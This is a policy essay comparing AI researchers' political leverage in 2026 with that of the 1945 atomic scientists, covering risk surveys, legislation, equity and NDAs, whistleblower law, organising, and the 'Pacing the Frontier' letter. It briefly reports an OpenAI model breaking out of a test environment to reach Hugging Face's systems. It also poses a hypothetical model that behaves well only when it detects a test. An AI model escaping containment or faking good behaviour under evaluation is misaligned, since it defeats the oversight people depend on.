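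More recent surveys have not produced agreement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025, over three rounds in which the experts could see each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. A "catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so it could fall far short of extinction.

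Those answers are hard to reconcile with the Forecasting Research Institute's. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower. But the institute's experts gave only a 62 per cent chance, even by 2050, of an event that might kill as few as 50 people. They also gave a 1 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is rapid, and 0.08 per cent if it is slow. Estimates from respectable panels differ so much that a senator could cite them to support very different levels of alarm.

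Researchers also disagree about what to do. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published on AI in October 2026, and that nearly 40 per cent wanted development of the most advanced systems slowed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same survey, reports that more than half wanted it slowed or stopped. About 64 per cent found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years, yet almost half expected AI's long-term effect to be good. The sample is small, but the answers suggest that AI researchers are not ready to agree on a three-part slogan.

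Disagreement among AI researchers makes it harder for them to influence policy, though the atomic scientists were also less united than the slogan suggests. They split over the use of the bomb, and in October 1945 three of the most famous physicists in the country endorsed the May-Johnson bill. Opposition to that bill united most of the others. AI researchers might similarly agree that companies should report dangerous incidents or submit to outside tests, since even someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent can support both.

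AI researchers also have support that the atomic scientists lacked. By September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all said that it was time to pace AI development, whereas Groves fought the scientists at every stage. But because their bosses agree with them, opponents can portray regulation as a plan by the leading companies to keep out competitors. McHugh, Sutton and colleagues report in *Big Tech goes down with GOP* that the investor David Sacks has raised this worry.

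### Existing laws, parties and money

Congress had almost no atomic energy law to build on in 1945, but AI already has laws and a dispute over who may write them. California requires the leading developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York and Illinois have copied its law, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). The companies and the White House have wanted federal law to override such state rules, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026), the policy scholar Blair Levin predicts that Democrats will refuse to override state laws broadly and that President Donald Trump will refuse to sign a bill that leaves them in force.

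AI researchers can also lobby state governments, whereas the atomic scientists could succeed only in Washington. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. Researchers can press for these measures whatever Congress does.

The atomic scientists' main opponent was the War Department, which did not pay for election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). An affiliate spent millions against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, and he lost his primary for Congress, which may deter other ambitious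 legislators from sponsoring similar laws.

The spending was less effective in November. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race. Supporters of regulation also had money, but much of it came from the industry. Anthropic gave $40 million this year to Public First Action, the main rival of Leading the Future, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. The atomic scientists had far less money, but nobody could accuse them of secretly acting for a weapons contractor.

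Party positions on AI are less settled than the spending suggests, which makes the situation more like 1945. Several Republican senators, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, have led efforts to regulate AI. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of a powerful House committee, supports a "kill switch" for models that go rogue. Democrats want stronger rules but disagree about licences, liability and taxes. Researchers can still find allies in both parties, as the atomic scientists did, but the parties may soon take fixed sides.

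### The opening in Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, with at least 250 of 435 House seats and 55 or 56 of 100 Senate seats. AI was one issue among many. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, cautions against reading too much into the local votes against data centres, because 21 of the successful measures were in one state, Ohio. WilmerHale, a law firm that advises companies, nevertheless expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda in January.

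A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four or five Republicans even if they all voted together. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which means 11 or 12 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably achievable but that overriding a veto would be very hard at today's level of concern.

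Trump's position is therefore decisive, and it shifted during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which at its first meeting ordered a report on AI risks and started work on a system for reporting incidents. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November, after the election, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. He seems to have become more willing to accept that the risks are real, but hardly more willing to bind companies by law.

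The atomic scientists had a much more sympathetic president than AI researchers have today. Truman had asked Congress for a law and came to support McMahon's bill firmly. Almost everyone in 1945 also wanted some law, because the Army could not run the atomic plants on its wartime authority indefinitely. The scientists first won by stopping a bill, which is usually easier than getting one through Congress. Researchers who want binding limits on AI need Congress to pass a bill, while the companies that oppose federal limits can win if it does nothing.

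Congressional hearings, which don't need the president's signature, offer the closest match to the conditions of 1945. From January, Democrats will control the committees and can summon executives and demand documents. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, House Democrats have already asked five leading developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release. McMahon's hearings let physicists teach senators what a law would have to cover, and AI researchers could do the same for Cantwell's committee.

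According to National Law Review, comprehensive AI legislation may not pass unless there is a major AI incident, but narrower measures on children's safety and chip exports have a better chance. Congress could also add some protections to bills it must pass, such as the annual defence bill, which a president is reluctant to veto.

There may be less time to legislate than there was in 1945. The Atomic Energy Act took ten months to pass with the president's help, and the Soviet Union first tested a bomb three years after Truman signed it. Attention in Washington will soon turn to the 2028 presidential election. Hashim and colleagues report that, by some estimates, AI could be training more powerful successors by itself as early as summer 2027.

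## Where AI researchers work and what binds them to their employers

Most of the physicists who lobbied Congress in the autumn of 1945 had little to lose beyond their wartime jobs. An AI researcher who tells Congress what a leading company is doing may lose shares worth millions of dollars, and American law does little to protect someone who warns of a danger that is not yet illegal.

### How concentrated the field is

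Most new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada go to work for companies. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, counts 442 people who finished AI doctorates there in 2024 and went to work in industry, universities or government. Companies hired 288 of them, or 65 per cent. In 2022 they hired 280, which was 77 per cent of a smaller total. Universities took most of the increase in graduates between the two years.

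The longer-term trend is strongly towards industry. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 21 per cent of new AI doctoral graduates joined companies in 2004 and almost 70 per cent did in 2020. They attributed the change to companies' advantages in computing power, data and pay. These figures exclude professors who have moved to companies in mid-career and the many engineers there who never took a doctorate.

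The companies' lead is much larger in building models. The research group Epoch AI lists 95 notable models from 2025. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of them to companies, one to a university and five to collaborations between companies and universities. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12, the Chinese company Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7. Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, partly for advancing the state of the art, so the list favours expensive systems, which universities cannot afford to train and which worry people most.

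The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. The 2026 figure is about four times the 1,300 scientific workers who, by the count of the atomic scientists' Federation, had worked on the bomb, though many of Anthropic's employees sell, administer or support the product. The number who know how to train a leading model is certainly much smaller, but the company does not publish it.

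Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for the most sought-after researchers drove some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Ordinary staff have been well paid too. In 2024 Anthropic advertised a job managing its leaders' calendars at $140,000 to $190,000 a year, plus shares, which were a major part of the pay.

### Somewhere else to go

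The Army funded all the sites where the atomic scientists worked, but many of them worked for it only temporarily. When the war ended, universities wanted them back. Bethe returned to Cornell, Fermi settled at the University of Chicago, and Gest went back to graduate study. They had earned ordinary salaries and had no financial stake in the bomb. Groves could threaten to prosecute physicists for revealing secrets, but he could not remove them from their university jobs.

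The atomic scientists' freedom to speak depended partly on timing. In the autumn of 1945, neither loyalty investigations nor universities' dependence on military money had taken hold, so speaking out carried less risk than at any time in the following decade.

An AI researcher can also take a job at a university, as 145 of the people who earned doctorates in 2024 did. But a university cannot provide the computing power to train a leading model. Ahmed and colleagues found that in 2021 companies' models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones. Researchers who need the largest models have to work for a company that owns one or persuade such a company to grant them access.

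Several employers want AI researchers, an advantage the atomic scientists lacked. In 1945 a physicist who quarrelled with Groves could not take the same work to a rival. A researcher who quarrels with OpenAI can go to Anthropic or Google, and California, where most of these companies are based, does not enforce agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. This makes it fairly safe to fall out with one company, but it does little for someone who objects to the whole AI race, such as Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

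The companies also tolerate a good deal of public argument. Curi describes loose policies that let researchers post frequently on X about the AI race, and several of Coxon's colleagues endorsed the warning and kept their jobs. The atomic scientists, by contrast, stayed silent for two months after Hiroshima because the War Department asked them to. AI researchers can usually voice opinions about their employer, but they take a much bigger risk if they reveal what they know, which is more useful to Congress than their opinions. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

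### Shares

The companies pay their staff largely in shares or options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. These vest, meaning that employees earn them gradually, usually over about four years. Someone who leaves normally keeps what has vested and forfeits the rest.

The Business Times reports that Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September. About $73 billion of that had vested, and the other $46 billion still depended on people staying at the company. Divided equally among 5,300 employees, the unvested gains would come to nearly $9 million each. The actual distribution is very uneven. The chief financial officer alone received options in 2024 that are now worth roughly $1 billion. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees hold at least $1 million each in vested shares. Hill, a marketplace for private shares,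 estimates that 598 employees other than the founders hold at least $100 million each. Both estimates come from models, because Anthropic does not disclose what individuals own.

Vested wealth can free people to speak, because someone with $10 million in the bank never needs to work again. Until recently, though, the money was hard to get. In 2025, Anthropic offered to buy back up to a fifth of the shares held by each employee with at least two years' service, capped at $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. To sell more, they had to wait for another buyback or a stock-market listing.

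Anthropic's listing, priced at $83 a share, makes it easier for employees to sell their shares, but only in stages. When trading opens, employees other than the founders may sell at most a tenth of what they own. They may sell a further 35 per cent once the company has published its annual results. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives a schedule that runs past the results for the second quarter of 2027. The schedule also covers former employees, so resigning does not let anyone sell sooner. In the meantime, a critic who holds vested shares might lower their value by giving a convincing warning.

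Anthropic's early employees will probably be less financially tied to the company by late 2027, because they will have had several chances to sell their shares by then. The thousands who joined in the past two years will still be strongly tied to it, because most of their shares have not vested.

### What people sign

Nearly everyone at these companies signs a confidentiality agreement, which covers unpublished research, code and plans and still applies after they leave. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based only on public facts.

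In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed, which helps explain why outsiders had heard so little about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the company, refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, valued the shares he risked losing at nearly $2 million.

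Within days of the report, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares, and it released former employees from the non-disparagement terms unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Kokotajlo kept his shares. That summer Anthropic acknowledged it had put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. It said it was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

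In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They said whistleblower laws did not help because these mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

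OpenAI changed its terms under pressure from press coverage, without being required to by a court or regulator. Another company could still write similar terms, within limits. California voids clauses that stop workers from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace, such as harassment, but training a dangerous model may be lawful. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, proposed a federal law in 2025, and his office's announcement, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still cited restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for it.

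### Access and visas

A researcher who leaves also loses access to unreleased models, usually the same day, and the companies publish little that would make up for this. Stanford HAI found that developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as the size of their largest models. A researcher who studies whether models deceive their users can continue this work elsewhere on released models, but these may lack the behaviour that matters most.

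Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. A physicist who left Los Alamos in the autumn of 1945 knew how to build a plutonium bomb, and most of that knowledge was still current two years later. An AI researcher who leaves in January may know little by summer about what the company is training. Former employees can tell senators how the companies work and which questions to ask, but only current employees can describe the newest models.

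Many researchers also depend on their employer for the right to stay in the United States. According to Stanford HAI, 55 per cent of those who earned American doctorates in software-related AI subjects in 2024 were not US residents. A foreigner on an H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. A top researcher could easily find a new job in that time, though a junior engineer might not, and neither could stop working for a year to campaign.

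Szilard, Franck, Fermi and Bethe were immigrants too, but all four had become American citizens by 1945. Foreign researchers may make up a smaller share of the field in future, because the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017.

### Labour law

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects "concerted activity", meaning joint action by employees over pay or working conditions. Employees don't need a recognised union to be protected. Two people acting together are enough, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which favours organising among AI staff. An employer may not fire employees for planning demands or striking over working conditions, but it may hire replacements during the strike and keep them afterwards.

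The National Labor Relations Act does not exclude employees for being highly paid, but it does exclude supervisors, who include anyone with the power to hire, discipline or responsibly direct others using independent judgement. It also excludes independent contractors, and courts exclude managers who set company policy. The leader of a research team may therefore have no protection, even though the company would probably mind losing that person more than anyone else on the team.

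What the employees are complaining about also matters. A danger to the general public is not normally a working condition. An employee could argue that a worldwide catastrophe would also affect the workplace, but Astral Codex Ten argues that this would fail because the harm has to affect the workplace more than everything else. Complaints about an understaffed safety team, or about plans to automate the researchers' own jobs, are more likely to succeed.

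In 1953 the Supreme Court let a North Carolina television station fire some technicians for disloyalty after they handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes. The technicians were in a dispute over their contract, but the leaflets did not mention it. AI employees who publicly called their company's model dangerous, without connecting this to their own working conditions, could likewise lose legal protection against being fired.

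Even employees whom the law clearly covers may wait a long time for help. In *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, Andrias, a law professor at Columbia University, writes that employers can delay recognising a union for months or years, that the penalties for illegally firing an organiser are nearly nonexistent, and that employers have to bargain only with their own staff. Only 1.3 per cent of workers in professional and technical services belong to a union.

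### Whistleblower laws

No general federal law protects private-sector employees who report a danger to the public. Congress has protected reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud against investors. Sayidali and colleagues write that most state laws cover only reports of legal violations, with New York as an exception.

California went further with SB 53, a law on advanced AI in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies may not prevent certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial public danger, or punish them for doing so. The largest must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and update the employee who made the report each month on their response.

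SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most of the people who train the models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. Unless the company has broken SB 53, the law protects only reports of danger from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Nobody died, and an employee who had predicted exactly that event might not have qualified for protection.

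SB 53 may not last in its present form. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a federal bill that would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The bill's sponsor hoped for a hearing in November.

Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the US Senate, would fill most of these gaps. Its sponsors include Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would protect an AI company's employee who reasonably believed that the company was failing to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The employee would not have to show that the danger was illegal or that it could kill 50 people. The bill also covers security lapses that might let a foreign power steal the technology.

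The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) adds that the bill would cover former employees and contractors and allow six years to file a claim. The bill offers no reward, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) programme that pays people who report fraud. Someone who gave up several million dollars in shares might win compensation for retaliation, but would receive no reward even if their report proved correct.

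The bill has plenty of support but has not passed. Twenty-two groups endorsed it in a letter to the committee responsible, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same text, and Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. In late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats in January.

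The European Union already has a general whistleblower law, a 2019 directive that protects employees, contractors, shareholders and former staff who report breaches of many EU rules. Since August 2026 these rules have included the AI Act. An employer that punishes someone who has made a report has to prove that it had another reason. People may go to a public authority without telling the company first, but can generally go to the press only if the authority fails to act or the danger is imminent. However, the directive covers only suspected breaches of the law, and the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The directive would also be hard to enforce for someone whose contract and office are in San Francisco.

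In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, a 1998 law gives broader protection to workers who reveal a danger to someone's health or safety, because it applies even if no one has broken a law. Since 2014, workers have also been able to take many such concerns to a member of parliament.

### Warning a senator

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco who helps train AI models finds evidence that an unreleased model behaves well only when it detects a test. Managers plan to use it inside the company anyway. The engineer wants to tell a US senator.

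The engineer can probably ask the senator to support stricter laws. California forbids employers to control their workers' political activities, and its courts have ruled that these include supporting a cause. The senator would learn much more from the test results, but the confidentiality agreement covers them.

SB 53 does not protect the engineer, because the engineer trains models and does not assess their risks. A colleague on the safety team could take the same results to California's attorney general if the danger seemed great enough. Even the colleague would be less safe going to the senator, because the law protects reports to "a federal authority", and it is unclear whether one member of Congress counts. State legislators are not listed.

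The engineer would be better protected if the company had broken a law. SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety plans they publish, so using the model without a promised check could violate it. Another California statute protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to a government agency or gives information to a public body holding an inquiry. A private conversation with a senator's aide might not count as either. A 2016 federal law also lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation.

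Securities law might also protect the engineer. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed, protects employees of listed companies who tell a member of Congress about suspected fraud on investors. If the company had assured investors that its models were passing their safety tests, the engineer could argue that the results pointed to fraud. The engineer therefore has a clearer right to tell a senator about fraud on investors than about a danger to the public.

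Labour law would probably not protect an engineer who acted alone. It might protect several colleagues who complained together to legislators that the company had cut the staff who monitor its models, though they still could not take the test results with them. The Supreme Court has accepted that employees may appeal to legislators about their working conditions.

An engineer who takes a concern to managers first may be ignored. According to Lau and colleagues, the *New York Times* reported in September that OpenAI staff had warned of lax supervision of the company's model tests, and that executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. An internal complaint also makes a later leak easier to trace. Astral Codex Ten warns that companies compare leaks with earlier complaints, and that they check how often each employee opened a leaked document, because someone agonising over it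 tends to read it more than most.

If the company then fired the engineer, it would probably give another reason. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch a few weeks earlier. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. The engineer would lose any unvested shares at once and might spend years in court trying to prove retaliation. Grassley's bill would at least give the engineer a claim, because it protects disclosures to Congress and bars companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration.

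Until Congress passes something like it, the engineer would be safest if a Senate committee subpoenaed the test results, since a confidentiality agreement generally doesn't excuse anyone from complying with a subpoena. But the committee would have to know the results existed, and someone inside the company would probably have to risk telling it.

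## The case for organising inside the AI companies

An engineer who warns a senator can expect little legal protection. The best researchers may not need much, because a company that dismisses them loses their knowledge and may struggle to replace it. People who favour organising inside the AI companies therefore think that if a few firms build the most capable models, and each depends on a few people, those people have bargaining power that nobody outside has.

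Belfield made an early version of this argument in 2020, when he attributed the successes of AI activists to a shared culture and a shortage of people with their skills. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, goes further and thinks that if a dozen top researchers threatened to leave, their company would want to negotiate even if no law required it to. He would therefore have researchers organise without official union recognition, avoiding the delays that Andrias describes.

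Garrison Lovely argues in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that researchers at the leading companies have limited time to organise. They are for now an irreplaceable part of a hugely valuable process, but they are trying to automate their own work. If they succeed, Lovely expects them to lose their leverage before everyone else does.

### Five sources of bargaining power

Belfield took five factors from Dau-Schmidt and Ellis's 2010 study of employers and unions: what the organisation sells, how bargaining is structured, how the organisation produces its goods, general economic conditions, and how committed employees are to acting together. In 2020 he thought all except the structure of bargaining favoured AI staff, but in 2026 the factors are more mixed.

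Strikes quickly hurt a company whose product needs constant upkeep, and a company that sells to the public has to care what the public thinks. Belfield thought this made Google easier to press than Palantir, which relies on a few large clients. Customer complaints helped push Sam Altman into renegotiating parts of OpenAI's Pentagon deal. Upkeep probably gives researchers less power than they think. Sofia Liguori, who resigned from DeepMind in October, told Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance and that their makers could not withstand strikes. But a finished model would go on answering questions while its researchers were on strike. They can mainly delay the next model, which hurts their company only as fast as its rivals catch up.

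The structure of bargaining still favours the employers, for the reasons Belfield gave. Few tech workers belong to unions, and confidentiality agreements keep them quiet. Steinhorn reports that when Liguori left, she published a DeepMind contract that bars researchers for life from expressing negative opinions of the company. After the publicity, the company began looking at amending it.

Belfield also thought AI companies could not keep running with only a few staff, because replacements were hard to find. DeepMind's staff made a similar point to Steinhorn in December 2026, saying that the company worries about people leaving and has made no layoffs in years. Belfield expected employees' advantage to shrink if companies moved from research to more routine work. AI itself is now a bigger threat to that advantage. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of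 its code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

On economic conditions, Belfield left open whether new graduates would arrive faster than companies could hire them. Since then, elite researchers have remained in great demand, while many ordinary tech workers have lost their jobs. Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*, counts close to 400,000 layoffs since 2025, more than 150,000 of them in the first half of 2026. An organiser therefore needs the elite researchers, who have the leverage but also the most money to lose.

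AI workers' commitment is hard to measure. Belfield cites a small British survey from 2019 in which 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all tech workers. He wondered whether newcomers would share the outlook of a field whose members had all attended the same few conferences. Anthropic alone has grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024. One DeepMind organiser told Steinhorn that Anthropic's staff were more "Dario-pilled" (devoted to their chief executive, Dario Amodei) than others, though some of them had begun to like the idea of organising.

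### If forty researchers threaten to leave

A worked example shows how these factors interact. All its numbers are invented.

Suppose a company has 400 researchers and expects to finish its next model in 12 months, two months ahead of its nearest rival. Forty of the researchers say they will leave unless outside evaluators can test the model before the company uses it to speed up its own research. The tests would delay the model by one month, while losing the forty researchers would delay it by three. Each month of delay costs the company $500 million in profit.

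Agreeing would cost the company $500 million, and losing the forty would cost it $1.5 billion. The forty would forfeit unvested shares worth $10 million each, or $400 million in all. (The company would get those shares back, but assume it spends about as much on hiring replacements.) The company stands to lose nearly four times as much as they do, so it might seem bound to give in. But its managers may not believe the threat, because few people would give up $10 million for a round of tests. If *p* is the chance that the forty really will leave, refusing costs the company *p* × $1.5 billion on average, and it does better to agree only if

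*p* × 1.5 > 0.5

which means that *p* has to be more than one in three.

If the rival offers each of the forty $8 million in new shares, they would lose only $2 million each by leaving, so the threat is much easier to believe. The company would also lose more, because some of its customers would follow them. If that raises its loss to $2 billion, it should agree once the chance that they leave exceeds one in four.

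Finally, suppose that no rival wants them and that AI can do most of their work. Their departure would delay the model by only half a month and cost $250 million, so the company would refuse even if it were certain they would leave.

| Invented case | Company's loss if the forty leave | Company should agree if the chance they leave is | First model of this kind appears, if they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
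| They leave the field | $1.5 billion | Above 1 in 3 | Month 14, from the rival |
| The rival hires them and saves two months | $2 billion | Above 1 in 4 | Month 12, from the rival |
| AI does most of their work | $250 million | Never high enough | Month 12½, from the company |

If the company agrees to the tests, the model appears in month 13, so the forty slow the field slightly by winning. They would slow it more by leaving the field altogether. If they move to the rival, they do not slow it at all, because the rival then finishes when their old employer would have. Yet the rival's offer makes their threat believable, so researchers who care about the pace of the whole field rely on a threat that would not slow it if carried out.

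AI might not weaken their position. If it did the routine work but everything else had to wait for decisions that only the forty could make, their departure might delay the company by six months and cost it $3 billion, and the company should agree if the chance of their leaving were more than one in six. Nobody outside the companies can confidently say which case is closer to the truth, and the answer probably varies by researcher.

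The company could also buy off some of the forty. Lovely tells a similar story about DeepMind. In 2014 its founders turned down a Facebook offer worth about twice as much and sold to Google, which had promised that no military would use their technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any human-level AI they built. The board met once. When the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised pay and share awards for them and their staff, and they stayed. Because people with their skills were scarce, the founders had won terms that Google would hardly have volunteered, but they could not make Google keep them. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini for classified work.

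### Pacing the Frontier

The largest joint action by AI company staff so far is the letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The signers wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that development might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said governments and companies might need to slow development to gain time, but that competition discouraged any company or country from doing so alone, and nobody had the means to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

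The signers did not yet ask anyone to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they did not want a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi says he thinks this was clever drafting. By asking only for preparation and leaving out the full scale of the danger, the organisers let people with very different fears sign.

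On the first day 1,134 people signed, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Zvi counted 1,224 the next day, Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* gives more than 1,290, and the total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) described the campaign in *Open letters about AI development*. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the first day's list in *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries, with 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Andrew Trask calculated from LinkedIn's staff numbers and slightly later signature counts that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The share among researchers was presumably higher, since the staff numbers include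 salespeople and lawyers.

Many of the signers held senior positions. Amodei signed, as did his co-founders Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah. So did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Other signers included Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and Anca Dragan, who leads Google DeepMind's work on safety and alignment. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now has his own company, had signed by 2 August. Two less senior signers, Liguori and Jacob Coxon, resigned in protest within three months.

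Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition. Anthropic also mentioned its own recent research on AI that improves itself. OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. On 29 July Altman told reporters at the Capitol that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, which reports the same remarks, credits OpenAI's researchers rather than the company with helping to shape the wording.

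Critics replied at once. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the companies' leaders that "they could just stop". Others suspected large companies of trying to keep out smaller ones. Catalini's question is the hardest to answer, though the signers had at least asked for an international effort. Sinofsky was partly right, because a company evidently can stop for a while. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. But as the signers had said, a company that stopped alone for long would mostly hand its lead to the others.

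The US government was already improvising restraints on AI companies. After suspending Anthropic's two models in June, it had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Nolan recounts. It was also close to issuing a voluntary process for reviewing the most advanced models, and must have begun work on it before the letter appeared. Congressman Ted Lieu cited the letter in support of a bill for an AI "kill switch". By the start of October OpenAI had signed an accord with President Trump, who announced his AI task force soon afterwards. None of these steps is the international effort the letter's signers requested.

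### Staff power or company policy?

The endorsements of Pacing the Frontier by Anthropic and OpenAI do not show that employees have bargaining power, since the signers had asked for government action at some later date and neither company gave anything up. Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI nearly eight weeks earlier, on 4 June. Its staff also signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's and five times that of Google DeepMind's. This may be because Anthropic hires more people who worry about AI, but it may also be because employees found it easier to sign something their chief executive had signed.

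Nearly a quarter of the first day's signers withheld their names, which suggests that signing still carried some risk, although some of them may have feared abuse from strangers more than trouble at work. Meta provides better evidence of independence. Its chief scientist and 61 colleagues publicly took a different line from Mark Zuckerberg, who runs the company and complained on the day they signed that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Their signatures do not seem to have changed Meta's policy.

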